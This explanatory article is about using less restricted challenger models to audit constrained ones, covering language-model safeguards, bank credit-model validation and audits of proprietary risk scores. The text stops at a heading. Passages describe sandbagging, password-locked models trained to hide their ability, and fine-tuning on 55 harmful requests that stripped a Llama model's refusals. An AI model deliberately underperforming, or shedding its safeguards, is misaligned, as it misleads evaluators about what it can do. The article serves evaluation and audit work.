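# Unconstrained Challenger Models as a Yardstick for Auditing Constrained AI Systems

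## What a less restricted model can show about a restricted one

A challenger model is a second model that someone builds or borrows to compare with the one being tested, which is already in use and is called the *production model*. Banks have long tested their credit models this way, a practice they call benchmarking, and developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) now run similar comparisons. The *validator* is the person or team making the comparison, who may work inside or outside the developer but is independent of the people who built the production model.

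Most production models work under *constraints*, which are deliberate limits on a model. A bank may require that a credit score never fall when an applicant's income rises, even if the data suggest it should. A language model's developer may train it to refuse some requests, put a filter in front of it, or route sensitive requests to a weaker model. Constraints meant to prevent harm are called *safeguards*. A model that lacks one or more of the production model's constraints can serve as a challenger. Comparing the two may help show how much a constraint interferes with legitimate work, what the production model declines to do, and what it hides. Hiding includes *sandbagging*, which here means performing below its true ability on a test.

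*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capability to do something from its propensity to do it, a distinction most later work follows. A single test score mixes the two, because a task counts as not done whether the model declined it or was unable to do it. Comparing the model with a less restricted challenger is one way to separate them.

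### The total gap and three narrower quantities

The starting point is a subtraction. Give both models the same tasks, score them the same way, and take:

total gap = challenger's score − production model's score, or G = C − P

G is easy to compute and hard to interpret, because several different things can feed into it.

One is the effort that went into the test. *Capability elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds, which are programs that lead the model through rounds of drafting and revision. According to research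 that AISI cites, the improvement can match that from five to twenty times more training compute. Hence:

elicitation gap = best score the same model could reach − score the test recorded, or E = B − R

Nobody observes B directly. A validator can only try harder and watch R rise, so every estimate of E is a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method is a claim about a test set-up, and cites work by the evaluator METR in which elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks more than the model version did. If a validator spends a week tuning prompts for the challenger but asks the production model one plain question, the validator will find a gap, and part of it will come from the difference in elicitation effort.

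The *alignment tax* is the performance on legitimate tasks that a model loses through training it to be safe or well behaved:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after, or T = U − A

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define T this way, with both scores from the same set of general tests. They attribute much of the loss to interference, in which updates that make the model safer also disturb parts of it that support general skills. They add that the choice of data, badly specified goals, poorly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of the benchmark can all contribute. T therefore measures the loss in general scores during a stage of training, and making the model safer may not account for all of that loss. T can also be negative if the training improves general scores.

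The *safeguard cost* is the loss on legitimate tasks from filters and routing around a model that itself stays unchanged:

safeguard cost = score without filters and routing − score with them, or F = A − D

Both formulas include A, the score of the safety-trained model before anyone adds filters. A cancels when the formulas are added, so U − D = T + F, provided all the scores come from the same legitimate tasks with the same elicitation. The elicitation gap, E, should be left out of this sum because it can overlap with T. If training taught the model to refuse a harmless request and a better prompt would get past the refusal, the lost point counts toward both T and E.

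### A worked example

Suppose a validator gives two models 100 tasks. All the numbers here are invented.

| Tasks | Production model solves | Challenger solves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that the production model refuses | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 80 that the production model attempts | 52 | 54 | 2 |
| All 100 | 52 | 68 | 16 |

Refusals account for 14 points of the 16-point gap, and the other 2 come from elsewhere. The challenger also fails 6 of the refused tasks, so refusing those did not add to the gap, at least at this level of elicitation.

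The 14 points are a cost only if the tasks were legitimate, such as a pharmacist's questions about drug interactions. If the tasks asked for the synthesis of a nerve agent, the constraint worked as intended, and the 14 points measure how much ability the refusals block. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a refusal as a non-informative response to a user's query, and note that it may come from the model's own training or from a separate classifier that monitors the traffic. On legitimate tasks, trained refusals count toward the alignment tax and classifier refusals toward the safeguard cost. Running the 20 tasks again with the classifier off would separate the two.

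The other 2 points may be due to chance, though they look like a small general loss of skill. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question when both have answered the same questions, because this removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, the standard paired method is the McNemar test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes an exact version that uses only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to be solved by either model, like a fair coin toss. With n such tasks, of which the less successful model solves m, the two-sided p-value is twice the chance of m or fewer heads in n tosses.

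A net difference of 2 can come from many different splits. Suppose the challenger solved 9 tasks that the production model missed, and the production model solved 7 that the challenger missed. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin land at least that unevenly about 80% of the time (p = 0.80). The split most favourable to a real difference is 2 to 0, and even that gives p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too conservative and prefer a "mid-p" variant, which gives 0.25 for a 2–0 split, still far above the customary 0.05.

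On the refused tasks, the challenger wins 14 disagreements and loses none (p ≈ 0.0001). This slightly overstates its advantage, because the validator chose those 20 tasks for the production model's refusals, so the production model could not win on them. A fairer test uses all 100 tasks. Adding the 9–7 split on the other 80 gives the challenger 23 wins and 7 losses (p ≈ 0.005). The overall gap is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although chance could easily explain the 2 points of it that come from the other 80 tasks.

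Miller's paired standard error supports the same conclusion. On the 80 attempted tasks with a 9–7 split, the difference is 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 5.0, against 7.5 if the validator had ignored the pairing. The 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +12. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual formulas give unreliable intervals on small test sets, including for paired comparisons, so this range is only a rough guide. At the same rate of disagreement, the validator would need about 1,200 attempted tasks for the 95% interval around a difference of this size to exclude zero. If the tasks come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, they carry less information than the same number of independent tasks. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

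Another easy check, which needs no formula, is to run the production model twice and compare the results. Language models usually answer with some randomness, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this sort, comparing two samples of the same model where no true effect can exist. If the production model solves 52 tasks on Monday and 55 on Tuesday, a challenger's lead of 2 tasks means little. The rerun would also show whether the production model refuses the same 20 tasks each time.

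### Ability revealed and ability taught

Suppose the validator now trains the challenger further, and it solves 80 of the 100 tasks. The total gap grows from 16 points to 28. What can the validator learn about the production model from the added 12 points?

The challenger may have had a latent ability to do those tasks, which training brought out. If the production model comes from the same origins, it probably has that ability too, and someone who got around its safeguards might reach it with little effort. Or the training may have taught the challenger something new, in which case the 12-point difference comes from the training and the production model never had the ability. The scores are 68 and 80 either way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical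 to anyone comparing only behaviour.

A bit of mathematics helps to show why a large jump in score settles so little. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in the common form that penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is:

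new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind multiplies what was there before. Take a task that the challenger gets right 1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.2. The odds of a right answer rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the success rate goes from 1% to 60%. On a benchmark that allows one attempt per task, this looks like a new skill. Yet a hundred attempts by the *untrained* model would have contained at least one right answer 63% of the time.

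Repeated sampling is therefore an obvious thing to try on the 12 tasks. Li and Liu call the behaviours that a model can practically produce under finite budgets its "accessible support". Training is elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent and creation if it brings new ones within reach. The boundary between the two depends on the budget, as they acknowledge. For example, an answer that turns up once in a million attempts is accessible to someone who can run a million attempts and recognize the right one.

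Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information the model had to absorb. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples. They then add up the differences in bits. Bringing out an ability the model already has should take far fewer bits than teaching it a new one. In their experiments, first teaching a model multiplication in a different notation turned a "teaching" task into an "elicitation" task and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The method requires the training records, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

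The clearest evidence that a little training can reveal a model's hidden abilities comes from models whose abilities were hidden on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the lost performance without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, while a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. The researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it. Nobody knows this in advance about an ordinary safety-trained model, and Greenblatt and colleagues concede that fine-tuning such a model may be eliciting an ability or re-introducing it. A UK experiment has since tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging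 when they do not know which models do it.

To interpret the 12 added points, a validator would want to know how often the earlier challenger solved those tasks when given many attempts, how much training it took to get from 68 to 80, and what the training data contained. If the data included close copies of the test tasks, the 12 points may reflect memorization rather than an ability that the training revealed or taught.

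### Three kinds of challenger

How much a gap shows also depends on where the challenger came from, because each origin holds different things fixed.

A less restricted model can share the restricted model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Comparing two such forms holds constant everything the model has learned, so on legitimate tasks, with equal elicitation, the gap between them is the performance lost to the safeguards that differ. The comparison cannot measure the alignment tax, the performance lost to safety training, because that loss is present in both forms. The less restricted form also still has constraints. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article on the earlier Mythos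 5 and Fable 5, reports that Mythos 5 had been fine-tuned for alignment.

**The same model, retrained.** The usual example is a *helpful-only model*, a version of a language model trained to carry out requests without the usual refusals and kept for testing. Developers who test it alongside the released version can report *pre-mitigation* and *post-mitigation results*, from before and after the safeguards apply. Developers may have to make the "before" version specially, because a model can be trained for skill and refusal at the same time, with no earlier, unrestricted version. The helpful-only and released models share the same design and original training but have different weights.

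Removing a model's refusals may not require changing it much. Bowen and colleagues retrained several of Meta's Llama models on just 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. One model with 8 billion parameters went from refusing 99% of a standard set of harmful requests to refusing none. Its score on multiple-choice chemistry questions barely moved, from 54% to 52%. With so little training, the retrained model's abilities are unlikely to come from newly learned chemistry. But fewer refusals did not reliably mean more right answers. On 39 open-ended versions of the chemistry questions, the same model's refusals fell from 80% to 8%, while its accuracy went from 18% to 15%. Bowen and colleagues reasonably put little trust in the automatic grading of those answers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every refusal conceals a solved task, as 14 of the 20 did in the invented example.

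When the challenger is a separately built model, the validator holds the tasks fixed and, with some care, the data. A bank can fit a flexible model to the same loan records as its constrained one, and the gap between them will be fairly close to the performance lost to the constraint, apart from differences in the two teams' skill. With language models from two different companies, almost everything varies at once, including the training data, model size and computing used in training. A 16-point lead for a rival company's model would be poor evidence of how much the production model's safeguards reduce its performance, and no evidence that the production model was hiding anything. It would at least show that the tasks can be solved and that the production model's failures on them are not due to a broken test.

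## Challenger models in bank model validation

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made independent criticism of models a norm for US banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

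### Effective challenge and benchmarking

The central idea is "effective challenge", the Federal Reserve and OCC's term for critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's weak points and get the model changed. They say a challenge's success depends on incentives, competence and influence. A developer whose bonus depends on launching a model has little incentive to find fault with it, and a reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics is not competent to challenge it. Even a sound report achieves nothing if managers can ignore it, so the agencies wanted validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or tightly restrict it, until the problems were fixed.

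The supervisors were wary of leaving this work to the people who use a model every day. Users seldom object to errors in their favour, and they may judge a model safe simply because its decisions look good for the bank.

The 2011 text defines benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from other data or models. For a credit model, the benchmark might be a vendor's model or records from a credit bureau. For securities, it might be a pricing model that is more accurate than the one in use but too slow to run every day. The pricing example shows that a benchmark need not be something the bank could put into production. An unconstrained credit model can likewise serve as a benchmark, even if the bank would never let it decide on a loan.

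The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to investigate the source and size of any discrepancy between a model and its benchmark. They warned that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction and may use different data or methods. They counted close agreement as evidence for the model but cautioned banks against taking too much comfort from it. Two models fitted to the same flawed records can agree and both be wrong.

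### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, SR 26-2. The agencies state in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. A footnote adds that they may still act where poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A bank that stopped building challengers would therefore break no rule in SR 26-2, but it could still face action if an unchecked model then did serious damage.

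The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. Smaller banks may find the new guidance relevant if they use many models or unusually complex ones.

The Federal Reserve text keeps the principle of effective challenge in slightly different words, and now calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organization. Orrick describes this as playing down validation independence, because the 2011 text covered separate reporting lines and pay in detail. The change is somewhat reasonable, since a separate department can still do poor work,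 but it makes one problem with challenger testing harder to guard against. A development team that builds its own challenger has a strong incentive to build a weak one, and beating a weak challenger is little evidence that the production model is good.

SR 26-2 still mentions benchmarking to other models, but only in a single phrase. In 2011 the supervisors gave it two paragraphs and treated it as part of ongoing monitoring. It now appears under "conceptual soundness", the part of validation that examines a model's design and assumptions. The agencies say that examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others. This fits machine learning fairly well. A model made of several hundred decision trees has little theory to examine, so a validator learns more by comparing it with another model.

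The new definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It probably wouldn't cover a bank's flat rule against lending to anyone with a recent bankruptcy, but it would cover a constraint inside a statistical credit model. Both apply to the same applicants, so a validator who tests only the statistical part may miss some of the drawbacks of the bank's limits.

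### Generative AI and the missing request for comment

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, from the guidance because they are new and changing fast. The principles still cover other machine-learning models, including those that predict whether a borrower will default. A language model that summarizes an applicant's bank statements for the loan officer would be out of scope. The agencies leave the choice of controls for such tools to each bank's risk management.

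The notice that accompanied the guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to follow the exclusion with a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, does not include the request. In September the OCC separately asked for comment on proposed guidance about banks' dealings with outside suppliers, and in November it extended the deadline.

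In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI models. Their sources said the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

On 4 November the OCC also issued a framework to guide its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. The framework leaves non-generative models under the April guidance and mainly covers generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It suggests that some model-risk principles may be instructive for these systems, and that a bank may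 adapt how often, how widely and how independently it tests them. For now, then, challenger testing is a mature practice only for credit models and similar models.

### A credit model with a constraint

Consider a model that predicts the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. The bank has imposed a *monotonic constraint*: if two applicants are identical except for income, the one with the higher income may never receive the higher predicted risk. In symbols, where p is predicted risk and z stands for everything else about the applicant:

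if income₂ ≥ income₁, then p(income₂, z) ≤ p(income₁, z)

Training can guarantee that a model built from decision trees satisfies this rule. When the training algorithm tests ways to split applicants by income, it discards any that would give the higher-income branch a higher risk. It also limits the predicted risk further down the tree so that later splits cannot reverse the order.

Banks want such rules for both interpretability and legal reasons. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), Agus Sudjianto and Aijun Zhang, two specialists with experience of model risk at banks, recommend considering inputs with a clear direction, such as income, because people can interpret them more easily. US lenders also have to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and without such a rule a model could produce a reason that makes little sense to the applicant, such as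 that their income was too high.

Risk does not always move in one direction as a variable increases. The nonprofit FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions among banks in a working group under an OCC project, gives the example of credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person is using. People with average utilization may be less risky than both those who are close to their limits and those who hardly use credit. In that case, a bank that forced predicted risk to rise with utilization across the whole range would underestimate the risk of people who hardly use credit.

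FinRegLab reports that lenders now take two broad approaches to model complexity. Some rely largely on constraints, limiting the depth of trees, the number of layers in a neural network, the choice of inputs or the relationships the model may learn. Others combine looser constraints with tools that analyse a finished model without altering it. FinRegLab does not estimate how much accuracy each approach loses. The loss would depend heavily on the bank's applicants and on which inputs it constrained, so a bank needs to measure it on its own records.

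A hypothetical example shows how a constraint can reduce accuracy. Suppose a bank's past borrowers fall into three equal groups by stated income, and 8% of the low-income group, 4% of the middle group and 5% of the high group defaulted. An unconstrained model that used only income would predict those rates. The constrained model cannot rate the high group as riskier than the middle group, so the best it can do is predict their average, 4.5%, for both.

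The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well a model ranks borrowers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the unconstrained model has an AUC of 0.583 and the constrained one 0.573, so the constraint lowers the AUC by 0.010. In a full model, other inputs might make up some of that loss.

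Whether the loss is real depends on how many borrowers are in each group. With 1,000 per group, the difference between 4% and 5% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced it. The unconstrained model may then have learned a quirk of one year's borrowers, and the constrained model might well do better on the next year's. With 100,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 0.09 points and the pattern is almost certainly real. Even so, it might exist because some people in the top group exaggerated their incomes. That would be a problem with the bank's income checks, which relaxing the constraint would not fix.

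### Testing the two models

A validator first makes the comparison fair. Both models should be trained on the same past loans, use the same definition of default and be tested on the same unseen loans. Ideally, some of the test loans come from a later period than the training loans, because a lending model is used on future loans. Bank validators can arrange all this because they have the model, its code and its records, unlike outsiders who audit a score without access to the model behind it.

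The choice of challenger matters at least as much. Suppose the production model is a traditional logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and the challenger is a large set of decision trees with forty extra inputs and no monotonic constraints. If the challenger wins, the validator cannot tell which of these differences was responsible. A more informative approach changes one thing at a time:

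| Model | Algorithm | Inputs | Income constraint | AUC on test loans (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production model | Logistic regression | Original | Yes | 0.760 |
| Challenger A | Decision trees | Original | Yes | 0.778 |
| Challenger B | Decision trees | Original | No | 0.781 |
| Challenger C | Decision trees | Original plus forty | No | 0.790 |

The total gap between the production model and challenger C is 0.030, but the income constraint accounts for only 0.003 of it, the difference between A and B. The rest comes from the algorithm and the extra inputs. A validator who had built only challenger C might have blamed the constraint for the whole gap. The order of the changes can also matter, because a constraint may reduce performance more once the model has inputs that interact with income. The constraint is therefore worth testing again with the larger set of inputs.

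The validator compares overall ranking first because it is easy to summarize. To judge whether sampling error could explain a difference of 0.003, the validator can draw borrowers at random from the test set, with replacement, score both models on the same draw, and repeat this a thousand or more times. If challenger B beats A in nearly all draws, sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Using the same borrowers for both models matters for the same reason that pairing test questions mattered in the comparison of language models.

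However, AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every borrower's predicted risk would leave it unchanged. The validator therefore checks *calibration* next, which is how closely predicted default rates match actual ones. The validator sorts borrowers into groups by predicted risk and compares the two rates in each. If a model predicts an average default risk of 5% for 1,000 borrowers, about 50 of them should default. If 80 do, the excess is more than four standard errors under the usual assumption that borrowers default independently. That assumption is doubtful, since a recession affects many borrowers at once, but an excess of 30 would still need explaining.

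Calibration matters because banks use the level of risk to set interest rates and credit limits. A challenger can rank borrowers better and still estimate their level of risk badly. This is often fairly easy to fix by adjusting the predictions without changing their order, so it would be unfair to dismiss a challenger for it. FinRegLab points out that the actual likelihood of default changes with the economy, while scores mainly provide a relative ranking.

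The validator then breaks the results down by segment, such as product, region, income band or length of credit history, because averages can hide differences between segments. FinRegLab reports that about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and that lenders find these people harder to assess. A challenger might do much better than the production model on this group and only match it on everyone else. If the income constraint does any harm, it should do so mainly among high earners, so a gap that is even across all incomes probably has another cause.

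A validator who compares two models on enough segments will find apparent differences by chance. With 40 segments and the usual 5% threshold, two would look significant on average even if the models were equally good. A surprising result is therefore worth retesting on loans that weren't in the first test before trying to explain it.

### The swap set

These figures all describe predictions, but a model can change thousands of predictions without changing any of the bank's approvals. The last step is therefore to find the applicants on whom the two models would lead to different decisions, a group that credit analysts call the *swap set*.

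Suppose 10,000 people apply and each model would approve 7,000 of them. Holding the number of approvals equal is important, because a model that approves fewer people will usually have fewer defaults for that reason alone. The models agree on most applicants and differ on 600 each way. All of the numbers are invented:

| Decision | Applicants | Default rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 6,400 | 3% | 192 |
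| Only the production model approves | 600 | 9% | 54 |
| Only the challenger approves | 600 | 4% | 24 |
| Neither model approves | 2,400 | Unknown | Unknown |

The production model's 7,000 loans produce 192 + 54 = 246 defaults, a rate of 3.5%. The challenger's produce 192 + 24 = 216, or 3.1%. The 6,400 applicants whom both approve cancel out of the comparison, so the difference depends only on the swap set:

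fewer defaults = 600 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 30

Looking at the swap set also gives a more precise estimate. If the bank had observed both default rates, and borrowers defaulted independently, the standard error on the difference of 30 defaults would be about 8.5, for a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 47. If the bank had instead run the two models on separate groups of applicants, with 7,000 loans in each, the standard error would have been about 21, and a difference of 30 could easily have been due to chance. The separate groups would contain different low-risk borrowers, and random variation in their defaults would add noise to the comparison.

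Thirty fewer defaults does not necessarily mean more profit. The 600 borrowers whom only the production model approves might take larger loans or pay higher interest, and the 600 whom only the challenger approves might repay so early that the bank earns little from them. A validator would normally compare profits as well. But the figure has a more basic problem.

### The missing outcomes

The bank has been using the production model, so it lent money to the first group of 600 and could observe that 9% defaulted. It rejected the second group, so nobody knows how many of those people would have defaulted. The 4% is therefore an estimate, quite possibly the challenger's own.

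If d is the true default rate in the second group, the challenger would reduce defaults by 54 − 600d. That means 30 fewer defaults at a rate of 4%, 18 fewer at 6%, no change at 9%, and 18 more at 12%. The data alone cannot rule out any of these rates.

The estimate may be too low because the challenger learned only from past borrowers, whom the bank had chosen to approve. For example, the production model might normally reject applicants with a recent missed payment, but loan officers might overrule it when an applicant has a wealthy co-signer. If the records omit co-signers, the challenger will learn only that borrowers with a recent missed payment usually repaid. It will then recommend lending to others with missed payments and no co-signer. The 2011 supervisors wanted banks to record and analyse such overrides, and those records can be used to check for this problem.

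Selection causes another problem even if no loan officer ever intervened. The challenger picked these 600 people from all the rejected applicants because it predicted low risk for them. Some of its predictions are wrong, and applicants whose risk it underestimated are more likely to make the list. The group's actual default rate will therefore tend to be higher than the challenger predicted.

The same gap in the records affects the earlier steps. If the validator measures AUC only on borrowers whom the production model approved, that model's predictions cover a narrow range, because the applicants it rated as risky are missing, and it loses much of its ability to distinguish between borrowers. The challenger was not used to select those borrowers, so it may look better by comparison than it would on the full set of applicants. A validator who reports the difference in AUC without mentioning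 this is probably overstating the challenger's performance relative to the production model.

One remedy is to check credit-bureau records, which may show that some of the rejected applicants got a similar loan from another lender and whether they repaid it. This is inexpensive and often helpful, but the other lender also chose whom to approve, and its terms may have been different.

The most direct remedy is to approve 150 of the 600 at random and see how many default. If 6 do, the observed rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8.5%. That would be decent evidence that the group is less risky than the 9% group, though the saving could still be anything from about 3 defaults to 45. The experiment costs money if the challenger is wrong, and a bank may reasonably decline to lend to people it has good reason to think cannot repay.

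Banks also run live trials in which the production model, or champion, handles most applications while the challenger handles a small random share. This tests the challenger under real conditions, but results come slowly because loans take time to go bad. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested supplementing the eventual test of long-range forecasts with early-warning measures, which for loans might mean payments missed in the first few months. They also recommended testing the original and adjusted versions of a model side by side against actual outcomes before replacing the original.

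### When the challenger wins for the wrong reasons

Even if the missing outcomes turn out well and the challenger really does have better results, a validator should exclude at least three other explanations before concluding that the production model is defective or that its constraints are too tight.

Overfitting is the most familiar of them. A flexible model can fit its training data so closely that it learns accidents as well as patterns, and FinRegLab notes that its performance then tends to deteriorate on new data. Testing on unseen loans catches much of this, but not all. If the validator tries 200 versions of the challenger and reports the one that did best on the test set, the test set has in effect become part of the training. Here is what the results might look like, again with invented numbers:

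| Loans used for scoring | Production model's AUC | Challenger's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Training loans | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Test loans from the same year | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Loans from the following year | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The challenger's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.02 and then to nothing. A validator who stopped at the second row would have reported that the constraints reduced performance, which the third row does not support. In 2011 the supervisors made the related point that good results on data set aside during development do not replace comparing forecasts with later outcomes.

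Leaked data, meaning information the bank would not have had when it made the decision, can give the challenger a much larger lead. For example, a database field may hold a customer's current credit limit, which the bank cut after the customer began to miss payments. A model trained on that field will appear to predict defaults very well. Splitting the data at random does not reveal the leak, because the training and test loans both contain it. One warning sign is that a single input supplies most of the challenger's advantage. The validator can check when the bank recorded that input, reconstruct its value on the day of the application, and run the comparison again.

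The third explanation is that the challenger is using a real pattern that the law bars the bank from using. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, ethnicity, gender and some other characteristics. Even if those characteristics are deleted from the data, a flexible model may reconstruct them from a combination of address, shopping habits and employment. If part of the challenger's lead comes from such a proxy, the bank should not try to match that part, because the constraint on its own model is working as intended.

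The scope of the law on this point was changing in 2026. Regulators had long read the fair-lending laws as also prohibiting disparate impact, in which neutral criteria disproportionately affect a protected group, unless the criteria serve a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. FinRegLab reported in April that the Trump administration intended to end disparate-impact liability and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had proposed removing it from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Some state laws also include the concept. Before treating the challenger's score as a target, a validator would need legal advice on which inputs the challenger may use.

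The comparison can also reveal that a constraint is itself unfair. FinRegLab observes that machine learning lets a lender produce and examine many more alternative models, some of which may be both more accurate and fairer than the one in use. For instance, a simple limit on credit history might turn away many people who would have repaid, while a different set of inputs would admit them without more defaults. The lender could discover this only by using a challenger without that limit.

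A bank may defend its constraint as prudent and worth some loss of accuracy. That can be a good defense, but in their 2011 guidance the Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to define and measure the conservatism they claimed, and warned that an assumption that is cautious in one model may not be cautious in another. For example, if the highest stated incomes are the least reliable, a seemingly cautious constraint that forces predicted risk to fall as income rises makes the model more lenient toward the applicants who need checking.

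For the bank with the income constraint, a gap in the results needs investigating. If the gap vanishes on later loans, the validator can leave the model alone. If it persists only among applicants whose income nobody verified, the obvious remedy is to verify incomes above some level and fit both models again. If it persists with verified incomes, clean dates and lawful inputs, the validator has a fairly strong case for loosening the constraint, and will need the influence that supervisors described in 2011 to get anyone to act on it.

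## Auditing a secret risk score with a model trained on outcomes

Bank validators can inspect the model they are testing, but outsiders often have only a list of people with each person's score, some facts about them and a record of what happened later. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) shows how to audit a proprietary score from such a list, without sending the model new cases or knowing how its maker built it.

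The auditor trains two models on the same people and the same features. A *mimic model* learns to predict the score and stands in for the production model, which the auditor cannot see. An *outcome model* learns to predict what people did, such as whether they defaulted on a loan. The outcome model is the challenger because it only has to fit the outcomes, without any limits the score's maker imposed. If the two models treat a feature differently, the difference is worth investigating.

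### How the comparison works

The two models need a form that makes them easy to compare, which rules out neural networks and large collections of decision trees. Tan and colleagues use an additive model, in which each feature makes its own contribution to the prediction:

prediction = constant + h₁(age) + h₂(number of prior offences) + h₃(sex) + …

Extra terms can cover pairs of features. Each h is a curve that the auditor can plot, so comparing the models is a matter of subtraction:

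difference for a feature = h in the mimic model − h in the outcome model

A positive difference means the score treats that feature value as riskier than the outcomes suggest.

Both models' predictions also have to be on the same scale. For example, a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting hardly tracked actual risk below 350, then rose sharply with it. Tan and colleagues therefore converted the score to a scale that rises evenly with the log-odds of the outcome before training the mimic model, assuming that the original score was meant to rise steadily with risk. The conversion makes the curves comparable, but it would hide a mistake in the score's overall scale.

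To measure uncertainty, they split the data many times, trained both models on each split and recorded how much the curves moved. The 95% interval for a difference is:

difference ± 1.96 × √(variance of mimic curve + variance of outcome curve − 2 × covariance)

In an invented example, the difference at some age is 0.18, the two curves have standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08, and their covariance is 0.002. The interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.33. If the auditor had trained the models on separate samples, the covariance would be zero and the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.38, which includes zero. Training both models on the same people narrows the interval, just as giving two language models the same test questions does when comparing their scores.

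Each interval applies to a single point on the curve, such as age 50. An auditor who scans whole curves therefore risks chance findings, just as a bank validator does when comparing many segments.

### Two scores with known ingredients

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores they already knew something about. One was a simple formula for estimating whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 features. The mimic model recovered these points and gave every other feature zero.

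The Chicago Police data, a harder test, contained 16 features, of which the police said the score used only 8. The mimic model gave almost no weight to the other 8, which included race and sex. Those features were useful in the outcome model, so the police had apparently given up some predictive information by leaving them out. The comparison detected this constraint from outside, and a bank imposes the same sort of constraint when it keeps a protected characteristic out of a credit model.

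### COMPAS and Lending Club

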